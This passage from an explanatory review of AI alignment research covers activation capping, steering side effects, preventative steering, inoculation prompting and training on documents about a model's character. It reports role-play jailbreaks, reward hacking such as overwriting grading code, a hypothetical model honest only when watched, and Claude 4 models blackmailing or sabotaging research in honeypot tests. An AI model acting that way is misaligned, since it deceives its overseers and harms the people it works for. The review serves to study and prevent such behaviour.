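A low position on the axis is an imprecise warning sign of harmful answers. In Qwen, the position during one response had a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5 with how often the model answered a harmful question in its next response. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

To limit the drift, the researchers used activation capping, which edits an activation only when it falls below a threshold τ on the axis:

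h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h·v is the activation's position along the axis. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 2, an activation of (3, 2) has position 3.4 and stays as it is. An activation of (2, −1) has position 0.4, so the formula adds 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and produces (2.96, 0.28), whose position is 2.

The best threshold was close to the default assistant's average position, and capping worked only when the researchers applied it at several layers at once (layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen). Capping cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four benchmarks. But the researchers chose the settings using the same tests, which probably makes the results look better than they are. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so about a quarter to a third would still work with capping.

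*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) later found that capping thresholds set on English text don't carry over to other languages. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to hold particular expectations about AI users. All four fine-tuned models had moved away from the assistant end of the axis, but capping them didn't change the expectations they had learned. Capping can keep a model close to its usual character, but it won't remove a tendency that doesn't depend on the axis.

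### Side effects and excessive strength

Steering one behaviour usually changes many others. Ong and colleagues steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each and scored the responses on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a reliable side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for steering in random directions. Much of this came from steering making the model more expansive or more terse.

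Researchers often check for side effects by measuring how similar two directions are, but in this study similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that each pair of directions has a single similarity score, even though steering along one can affect the other's trait differently than the reverse. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict the effect on refusal, so a developer can't use similarity to show that an edit is safe.

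Ong and colleagues had more success by estimating how a change to activations at one layer would affect later layers, using only text from the unsteered model. Their method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged.

A simple prompt often does better than steering. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two small Gemma models, using 500 concepts. Any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than the best prompt also caused more side effects. The table shows results for the smaller model, on scales from 0 to 2. The A-PSR method learns how strongly to steer at each word.

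| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The difference of averages, the usual way to extract persona vectors, did poorly. The concepts tested weren't chosen as character traits, so the result may not fully apply to traits, but it's a reason to try a prompt before steering. The main advantage of steering is that a developer can adjust its strength continuously.

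Stronger edits generally have larger side effects, and edits that are too strong make the model's text incoherent. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that this happens at lower strengths when the edit pushes a model towards an extreme persona than when it pushes towards neutral behaviour, and that a standard test of instruction-following missed the early stages. When Anthropic steered against traits that models had picked up from bad training data, the traits weakened but the models became less capable, which is one reason it also tried steering during training.

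Very weak steering may have no effect. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers push slightly altered activations back towards ones that occur naturally, and that steering works by moving an activation far enough to settle in a different natural region. If so, useful steering is strong enough that later layers don't undo it, but not so strong that it breaks the model.

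### Whether a steered model has a disposition

While the edit is on, a steered model tends to act in a certain way across many situations, including new ones. This tendency fits the definition of a disposition, but it belongs to the model and the edit together and disappears when the developer switches the edit off.

Adding the same vector at a layer every time is equivalent to storing it once as a constant alongside the weights, so a developer could easily make the edit permanent. Whether the edit is temporary may therefore matter less than it seems, and less than what the behaviour depends on after the edit.

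Suppose the wary model, which declines to cheat only because someone might check, refuses whenever an internal score is above zero. The score is 3 when a check seems likely and −1 when it doesn't. Steering adds 2, raising the scores to 5 and 1, so the model refuses in both cases and looks honest. But the gap of 4 remains. If a stronger temptation lowers both scores by 2, to 3 and −1, the model cheats again when a check seems unlikely. Under the same temptation, an honest model that scored 3 in both cases would drop to 1 and still refuse.

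Steering with a fixed strength can't change which circumstances matter to the model at the layer where it acts, though later layers can alter this arithmetic. Capping can, because it raises only the low scores. With a floor of 1, the wary model would refuse in both cases, even under the stronger temptation. But it would still have no reason to be honest, and would go back to cheating without the cap.

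Evidence also suggests that a model's original tendencies persist under the edit. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers steered models away from the question they were answering. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and tried to return to the question. It did this in only 2% to 3% of responses and succeeded about half the time. When it was not steered but was given an off-topic opening to continue, it tried to return in 7% to 13.5% of responses and nearly always succeeded. The steering weakened the tendency to stay on topic without removing it. Likewise, when Zeng and colleagues added the "evil" vector to gpt-oss-20b, the model sometimes began to reason towards a harmful answer, then referred to its safety policy and refused.

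Storing the edit in the weights doesn't guarantee that its effect will last, either. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that such edits survived routine fine-tuning, but that in some runs the model still went back to its old behaviour.

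## Changing activations during training so that a trait is not learned

Anthropic also developed preventative steering, which avoids the drawbacks of steering at run time by changing activations only during fine-tuning. It steers the model towards the unwanted trait. To keep a model from becoming sycophantic, a developer adds the sycophancy vector while the model trains on examples of flattery, then removes it when training ends. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. The vector already shifts the model's personality to fit the data, so training doesn't have to change the weights to produce that shift.

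### A toy model of preventative steering

Suppose a single number measures how strongly a model expresses a trait, and the training data demand a level of 1. The steering supplies a, and the weights supply w, which starts at 0. If the loss is the squared error,

L = (w + a − 1)²

then training brings it to zero by moving w to 1 − a. Once the developer removes the steering, only w remains. Harmless data demand a level of 0, so the loss becomes (w + a)² and w moves to −a.

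| Steering (a) | Trait after training on bad data | Trait after training on harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.4 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

At a = 0.6 the model learns 40% of the trait, and at a = 1 it learns none. At a = 1.4 the steering supplies more of the trait than the data contain, so training pushes the weights away from the trait to compensate. On harmless data, any steering has this effect. A developer who steers as a precaution might therefore produce a model with the opposite fault, such as contradicting users who are right.

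### Persona vectors during fine-tuning

Anthropic tested preventative steering on datasets that make models evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. Some of these look fairly innocent, such as a set of maths questions with wrong answers, but training on that set produced all three traits. Preventative steering limited these changes with little or no loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, whereas steering against the traits after training lowered MMLU scores.

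Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested the method when the model also had something useful to learn. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. A new fact looks much like an invented one to a model that has seen neither, so learning the facts can also make the model more likely to make things up. Both kinds of steering brought hallucination back to its original level, but their side effects were very different.

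| Training | Steering strength | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then steering against hallucination | 2.0 | 37% |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |

The toy model can't explain the fall from 93% to 79% because it includes only the trait. Stating a newly learned fact may require some of the same willingness to assert unfamiliar things.

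For harmless data, Chen and Arditi used ordinary medical answers and answers that Qwen had written itself. The evil score started near zero and stayed there, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from low levels to about zero. MMLU hardly changed. These drops match the toy model's prediction that steering on harmless data pushes a trait below its starting level. But the scores can't go below zero, so a model at −0.6 and a model at −1.4 would get the same score. The experiment therefore shows that precautionary steering did no obvious damage, but not whether it overcorrected.

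MMLU also doesn't measure changes in safety. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, steered three models towards hallucination while training them on data that teach it. As they increased the steering, the success rate of harmful requests from the HarmBench test set fell from 61% to 22% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 72% to 4% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 91% to 6% in Qwen 2.5 14B. Hallucination stayed at 70% or higher in all three. Part of the safety improvement may have come from restoring refusals that the hallucination data seem to have weakened.

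Steering towards sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, the HarmBench success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, but compliance with unsafe requests from another test set fell. MMLU scores changed by about two points at most as the steering increased, so these effects could not have been detected from MMLU alone. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once. They also steered at a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, which may partly explain why hallucination was suppressed so weakly in the audit.

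Preventative steering with the "evil" vector has worked better. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average when Qwen 2.5 7B was fine-tuned on subtly harmful code and advice. The model could still learn harmless tasks from examples, such as algebra with the operators' meanings swapped.

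Steering during training failed in reinforcement learning, however. Ordinary training on maths problems raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With weak steering towards "evil", accuracy stayed at 66%, and with strong steering it fell to 38%. This is probably because in reinforcement learning the model writes the answers it learns from, so steering can make those answers worse. Steering can't do this when the model trains on demonstrations, which are already written.

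### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the concept away instead of supplying it. The developer chooses directions for unwanted concepts and deletes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. For a direction v of length 1, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − (h·v)v

With the toy flattery direction (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (3, 2) has position 3.4 along the direction, so the edit subtracts 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.96, −0.72), whose position is zero. If training moved the original activation further along the direction, the edit would delete that movement too, and the loss wouldn't change. The gradient along the direction is therefore zero, and the model has to fit the data another way. A model trained on insecure code, for example, could learn to be malicious in general or just to write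 a certain kind of bug. If the deleted direction captures malice, learning to write the bug is easier. After training, the developer stops deleting the direction.

The method depends on the model having such an alternative. Fel and colleagues analyse what happens when a developer deletes a concept that a trained model already uses. Let β be how strongly the output depended on the concept, and Pw the part of the later weights that the deletion leaves usable. For a squared loss, the first training step of size η restores

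η ‖Pw‖² β

of the lost dependence. If β = 1, ‖Pw‖² = 0.5 and η = 0.1, one step restores 0.05. The old representation receives no gradient, so the effect grows back through other directions. A developer can't prevent this by shrinking Pw to nothing, because the model reads the concepts it needs through the same weights.

Deleting a concept also stops the model from using it legitimately during training. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes editing the weight gradients instead, so that the model can still use the concept. But the model can then more easily relearn the trait in another way, as Goodfire found when it deleted pirate-speak from weight updates.

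A related method, *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026), constrains features during training and can work well against emergent misalignment, but only briefly. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features of Llama 3.1 8B before and after training on bad financial advice. They kept 20 features that made the original model misaligned when strengthened and made the fine-tuned model less misaligned when weakened. Then they trained the original model again, adding a penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in a frozen copy of the original model. If a harmful feature has a value of 2 in the copy, a value of 5 in the model being trained adds a penalty of (5 − 2)² = 9, while a value of 1 adds no penalty.

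Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers after the one where the penalty was measured avoided most of the incoherence. A penalty on the same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad data, such as legal advice and insecure code. Across six kinds of data, emergent misalignment fell by 93%, while the models still learned the narrow bad behaviour almost as well as before. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found this a better trade-off than preventative steering or inoculation prompting.

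The penalty sends gradients through a measurement, so training could in principle easily find a way around that measurement. With longer training the misalignment did return, even when the later layers were frozen. Replacing the activations at the measured layer with the original model's removed the misalignment again, so it was passing through that layer in directions that the 20 features didn't cover. Adding newly discovered features to the penalty kept misalignment lower, but a developer would have to keep finding new ones.

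### Asking for the trait in the prompt

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to each training prompt, leaves the responses unchanged, and drops the request after training. The method needs no access to activations. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues developed it independently of Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, and both groups published it in 2025 under the title *Inoculation Prompting*.

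Tan and colleagues first trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the trained model answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. A model trained without that line learned both habits. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd tastes in art and music. In each case the line greatly reduced emergent misalignment, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

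With this method, a model can also learn useful skills from bad examples. Wichers and colleagues took a Qwen model with no assistant training and trained it only on programming solutions that hardcode the expected answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems properly after training than before. Presumably it learned to follow instructions and write valid code without learning to cheat.

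They recommend choosing a prompt by measuring, before training, which candidate brings out the unwanted behaviour most. In four of five cases this predicted how well the candidate would work, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the Qwen model never cheated when prompted to, so the test couldn't rank the candidates.

Kaczér and colleagues found that inoculation was less effective than preventative steering against emergent misalignment but interfered less with the narrow behaviour. The table gives the percentage of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers that were misaligned, from single runs.

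| Training data | General questions: no defence | General: steering | General: inoculation | Same subject: no defence | Same subject: steering | Same subject: inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 53.2 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 16.5 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 18.1 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.5 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 14.7 |

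Inoculation removed about 42% of the emergent misalignment on average, and it worked better in a model with 32 billion weights. A developer wouldn't normally want a model to give bad medical advice, but the right-hand columns matter because useful lessons can also be linked to a trait. In the reinforcement learning test, the model reached 91% accuracy on the maths problems with inoculation, the same as with ordinary training. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) also cites a practical success in MacDiarmid and colleagues' 2025 study of reward hacking in production reinforcement learning.

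An inoculated model may still have learned to show the trait on request. Tan and colleagues brought out the suppressed traits fairly easily with other system prompts, including one that only described the security of the model's code. Inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to misbehave when asked to. Training on examples of refusal might fix that, but a low score on ordinary prompts doesn't by itself show that the disposition is absent.

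This can't be the whole explanation, because then any distinctive phrase would work as well as a request for the trait. When Grant and colleagues used neutral instructions or random sentences while training a model on evil answers, the model learned at least 95% as much evil as it did without them. Replacing the persona vector with a random one was just as ineffective, so the content of the prompt or vector evidently matters.

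### Whether both methods explain the trait away

According to a common account, both methods work by explaining away the trait. The vector or prompt makes the bad data less surprising, which leaves less for the weights to learn. Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, express the idea mathematically for training on preferences. They measure how much steering towards a concept raises the probability of a response y:

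A(y) = log π_steered(y) − log π(y)

Then they subtract λA(y) from the observed reward, where λ is how much the concept contributed to that reward. Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 2, and steering towards flattery raises its probability from 1% to 4%. A(y) is log 4, or about 1.39, so with λ = 1 the reward falls to 0.61. If steering doesn't make an answer more likely, the answer keeps its full reward.

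If preventative steering explains the trait away in this sense, adding the vector should lower the loss on data that express the trait. Grant and colleagues measured this in Qwen 2.5 7B, using intensely evil answers. They compared the vector with a rotating set of three prompts and, to make the comparison fair, chose strengths at which both interfered about equally with a harmless habit, writing in capitals. After training, the evil score was 92 out of 100 with no defence, 33 with the vector and 32 with the prompts. But before training, the two methods had opposite effects on the loss.

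| Added to the model | Loss on the evil data |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.70 |
| Prompts asking for evil | 3.36 |
| Neutral prompts | 3.83 |
| "Evil" vector, strength 2 | 3.97 |
| Random vector of the same length | 3.94 |

The vector lowered the loss at strengths up to 1, with the largest drop at 0.75. At higher strengths the loss rose, but the evil score after training kept falling, from 63 at strength 1 to 33 at strength 2 and 3 at strength 9.

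The toy model has the same pattern. Before training, w is 0 and the loss is (a − 1)², which is lowest at a = 1. Below that point training raises the trait, and above it training lowers the trait. Grant and colleagues derive the equivalent for a real network. Steering adds εv to the activation h at every word position t, so by the chain rule

dL/dε = Σ ∇L(hₜ)·v

The loss is therefore lowest where the training pressure along v changes direction. In the measurements, the "evil" vector at strength 2 reversed that pressure, while the prompts reduced it almost to zero.

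Explaining away fits inoculation fairly well, but it describes preventative steering only up to the strength at which the vector supplies as much of the trait as fitting the data requires. Above that strength, training pushes the model away from the trait. This difference may be why steering is much better than inoculation at removing a trait the model already has. Grant and colleagues trained an already intensely evil model on more of the data that had made it evil. Using the vector during this training left the model's score 61 points lower than training without it, while the three inoculation prompts lowered the score by less than one point. Asking an evil model to be evil probably changes little, whereas the vector adds the same amount whatever the model is like. In a milder case, a single fixed prompt did somewhat better, lowering the score by about 5 points, compared with 28 for steering.

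The toy model predicts the wrong amount of learning. If a strength of 0.75 corresponds to a = 1, the trained model should learn no evil at that strength, yet its evil score was still 63 at a strength of 1. Training must therefore also teach the trait in ways that don't depend on this one direction. When Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the gradient along the "evil" direction, with no other defence, the model scored 89.6 instead of 90.0. Forcing that part to push against evil reduced the score to 0.5, although continuing for longer made the model incoherent. With inoculation in place, deleting that part of the gradient made no difference, so inoculation must rely mostly on something else, which nobody has yet identified.

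### Knowing what to block

Every method here requires the developer to know which trait the data might teach. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of inoculation, and it applies equally to steering and ablation. For example, a developer reading a dataset about recorder solos would have little reason to suspect that it could teach malice.

Persona vectors can help find such problems. Anthropic compares each training answer with the model's own answer to the same prompt and measures the difference along a persona vector, which predicts how training will change the trait. In real conversations, this method caught examples that a language model judging the text had missed. For instance, answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination. The method only works for traits that already have a vector.

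Knowing the trait's name isn't always enough either. In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a model against sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Steering vectors can fail too. Grant and colleagues found that the hallucination vector barely protected Qwen3 4B, which scored 98.5 with steering and 99.2 without. They could have predicted this before training by checking whether the data pushed the model along that vector, which they didn't. The same check correctly predicted that an "evil" vector would also reduce sycophancy but that a sycophancy vector would do little against evil. The check can be wrong, but it takes far less compute than a training run.

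A developer can sometimes avoid describing the trait by adding good data. Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5% ordinary, harmless conversations into the training data, choosing those that an aligned model predicted much better than misaligned models did. This reduced emergent misalignment by 94.3%, nearly as much as steering, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. They consider it the best of the methods they tested. However, it produced more incoherent answers than steering, and a developer needs a few misaligned models to choose the conversations.

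All of these methods would have difficulty with the wary model described at the beginning, which is honest only when someone might check. A developer would need a prompt or a direction for exactly that tendency to stop training from teaching it. Examples of ordinary lying would give a direction for dishonesty, which may not help because the demonstrations that make a model wary may contain no lies.

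## Training on documents that describe the model's character and inner life

A written description can explain the difference between the honest model and the wary one, which demonstrations may not show. For example, a story can describe an AI that finished a dull job properly because somebody would depend on the result, even though it knew nobody would review the work. In synthetic document training, a language model writes thousands of such stories, as well as articles and essays about the character a developer wants.

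### How a statement can change behaviour

Suppose a model trains on articles describing a chatbot called Marlow that always answers in rhyme, but none of the articles contains a rhyme. If a prompt later introduces the model as Marlow, a rhyming answer is still the most likely continuation, given what the model has learned. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the information that shapes the answer comes from training rather than the prompt. Anthropic's models learn in assistant training that they are Claude, so documents about Claude can affect what they predict, and therefore write, when they answer as Claude.

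This works only if the model accepts the statement as true and applies it to itself. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested acceptance by implanting false claims. The researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model listed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, proposed ideas for each kind, wrote the documents, and criticised and revised them. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag in front of each synthetic document. Without those two precautions, the trained model brought up the claim too often when answering unrelated questions.

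The researchers implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They taught one version that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven. Most of the claims influenced practical tasks like this, as well as rough estimates several logical steps away. The model also generally stuck to the claims when a prompt told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, or when a second model argued against the claim over four turns. When the researchers put the claims in a system prompt instead, the model used them but often abandoned them when challenged in the same ways.

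Claims that contradict basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. A claim about one AI's character contradicts much less of what a model knows, though it may conflict with general expectations about AIs.

### Documents about reward hacking

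In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues applied the method to a model's own conduct in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents. In one set, Claude never reward hacks, Anthropic's training environments are secure, and following the user's intent is the most efficient way to earn reward. In the other, Claude hacks whenever it can, the environments are vulnerable, and hacking is the most efficient way to earn reward. The documents discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it. Both sets use reward-hacking terms about equally often, so exposure to the topic alone shouldn't make models trained on them differ.

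The researchers trained several base models on either 92 million tokens of the "never hacks" documents or 150 million tokens of the "always hacks" ones (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Then they gave the models tasks that made it tempting to cut corners. In one, the model had to list potential political donors and was told that only the number of names and their wealth would count. The prompts included a few examples of good answers, none of which involved a hack. The table shows percentages of responses for the two most capable models.

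| Model and measure | Before | After "always hacks" | After "never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL: reward hacking | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Haiku: reward hacking | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| XL: reasoning about how to get reward | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Haiku: reasoning about how to get reward | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

The changes in hacking are small, and the measure is loose. One of its criteria is whether the model used "overly complex or pretentious language", which might also appear in an answer that isn't a hack. The "always hacks" documents didn't increase hacking in a model called L, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain, and the "never hacks" documents didn't reduce it in the smallest model, which had trouble staying on task. The change in reasoning is better evidence, because it grew steadily with model size and the examples in the prompt contained nothing like it.

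The "never hacks" documents also increased reasoning about reward. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of them explain that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. A developer who gives a poor reason for good behaviour may therefore teach the model that reason along with the behaviour. In this case, the result would be closer to the wary model than to the honest one.

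More serious hacks were rare. After a little reinforcement learning that rewarded only answer format, the "always hacks" version of Haiku tried to overwrite the function that grades its code in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for the ordinary version and 0.01% for the "never hacks" version. Realistic assistant training then removed nearly all the attempts to overwrite tests and most of the added deception. Some smaller effects on hacking and sycophancy remained, more often after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The researchers suggest that this is because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers rather than on demonstrations from outside.

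An effect could also return after it had apparently disappeared. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues trained the models to be helpful, after which none of them reasoned much about reward. They then rewarded the models for hacking. All of them hacked more, but those trained on the "always hacks" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. Models trained on either set of documents also wrote fewer correct Python functions. Hu and colleagues described the work as preliminary, and they used far more text about one subject, all at the end of pretraining, than a model would normally be trained on.

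### Falling back on stories about AI

By May 2026 Anthropic was using documents to correct a fault in its own products. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Jonathan Kutasov, Adam Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, investigates why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in the agentic misalignment test. The researchers considered three possible causes: alignment training accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training generalised badly, or alignment training left a gap, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs.

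Anthropic concluded that a gap in Claude 4's alignment training was mostly responsible for its misbehaviour on the blackmail test. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations with a user, whereas in the test the model works alone with tools. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of the training on a smaller model, misbehaviour on the test fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas it would have risen if the training had rewarded blackmail.

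The blackmail prompt reads like the opening of a thriller, and AIs in thrillers often turn on people. The persona selection model, which Anthropic published in February 2026, offers an explanation of how this could affect a model's behavior. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) describes it as the idea that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that later training assembles the assistant from those characters.

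Documents about upright AIs could make ruthless behaviour much rarer, even if none of them mentions blackmail, by lowering the model's starting odds that an AI character is ruthless. Suppose those odds are 1 to 9, and the blackmail prompt is six times as likely to open a story about a ruthless AI as one about an upright AI. After the prompt, the odds are 6 to 9, so the model continues as the ruthless character 40% of the time. If the documents lower the starting odds to 1 to 49, the same prompt gives odds of 6 to 49, or 11%.

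To test the hypothesis, Anthropic changed the AI's name in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, although the rate was still quite high for Claude. We would expect this if alignment training had attached good behaviour to the Claude character without changing the model's expectations about other AIs. A slightly different explanation is that a strange name might make the scenario look more like fiction.

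The researchers then tried to change those expectations. They gave a base model Claude's constitution and had it write stories about a superintelligent AI that embodies the constitution. They trained one model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on general conversations, and another only on the conversations. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, even though the stories were plainly fictional and didn't focus on blackmail or the other situations in the tests. The two Claude models they mainly used, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so they couldn't have learned about it in pretraining.

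### Refusals with and without reasons

Before training on documents, Anthropic tried training on situations like those in its tests. The three tests, which it calls honeypots, each tempt the model to reach a goal unethically, by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar situations, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model declined, and fine-tuned on those. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. Choosing responses with the reward model that Anthropic used at the time worked even worse.

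Adding an instruction to the system prompt while the model wrote its responses, then deleting it before training, gave much better results. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving final decisions to humans. The model also refused to misbehave in these responses, but it explained its reasons more fully. For instance, it pointed out that changing performance data would be falsification and looked for a legitimate way to object to an unfair comparison. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and increasing the dataset to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

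The researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning, so the explanations were part of the visible answer. They also found that misbehaviour fell further if they used a different instruction, which told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, and left it in the training prompts before well-behaved responses. The response here contradicts the request, unlike in inoculation prompting, so training teaches the model to behave well under pressure.

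Training a model on situations that closely resemble a test makes the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. Anthropic therefore looked for training data that would improve the results without resembling the test.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

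The best such data came from conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. In one example, the person in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated outage, and suggests letting the system act alone only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

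Anthropic produced these conversations in six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem related to a section.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude improve that message, for example by removing details that a real user wouldn't give.
5. Generate a reply under an instruction to follow the constitution.
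6. Have Claude review the whole conversation against the relevant section and rewrite the reply.

Three million tokens of this material worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots. The resulting model also did better on an automated assessment covering many other kinds of misbehaviour.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals of similar temptations | about 30 million | 15% |
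| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, skipping step 4 | – | 2% |
| Advice, skipping step 6 | – | 19% |

Conversations about the same dilemmas barely helped without the final rewrite, so the choice of subject alone can't explain much of the improvement, most of which depended on what the replies contained. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of explaining the reasons, because rewriting a reply with the constitution at hand can also change its tone, advice and values. Khursheed and colleagues varied only the reasons in a constitution, using a smaller model, and found that this made little difference.

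### Teaching the constitution through documents

If explanations of Claude's values help, the natural next step is to teach all of them. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution* with this kind of learning in mind. They generally prefer judgement to rules, and try to explain the rules they do include, because they think even narrow training can change a model's understanding of who Claude is. They give the example of a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. Following it even when it didn't serve the person might teach the model that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

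To turn the constitution into training documents, Anthropic had Claude list about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divide them into several thousand subtypes. Claude wrote several documents for each subtype, a fresh copy of Claude edited them, and a final step scored them and removed those that didn't fit the constitution. Anthropic told Claude to vary the documents and include some that criticise the constitution. It also banned common names such as Chen and Sarah, to reduce repetition, and warned Claude against inventing facts about the world, because the trained model might later repeat them.

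Some documents asserted that Claude behaves in a certain way, or that AIs with one of the constitution's traits tend to have the others. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web material or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution. The researchers suspect that free discussion lets the model explore details that a list of instructions would leave out.

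They also converted each set of documents into conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately than models trained on the conversations, and invented less about it. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues think this happens because models learn different things from documents and conversations. A pretrained model has learned most of its facts from documents, so it readily treats a new document as a source of facts. Conversations mainly teach it how an assistant should use what it knows. If a conversation contains unfamiliar claims about Claude, the model might learn the claims, or it might learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about its values. Anthropic calls this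 a hypothesis and says it doesn't fully understand the difference.

A model could also memorise the constitution without being influenced by it. To test this, Anthropic compared models trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents. Models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often, which makes pure memorisation unlikely. However, the smaller datasets also differed in content, and the models still described Claude's beliefs differently from their own. In related work on model spec midtraining, Anthropic used documents about a model's intended values to influence what the model learns from later fine-tuning.

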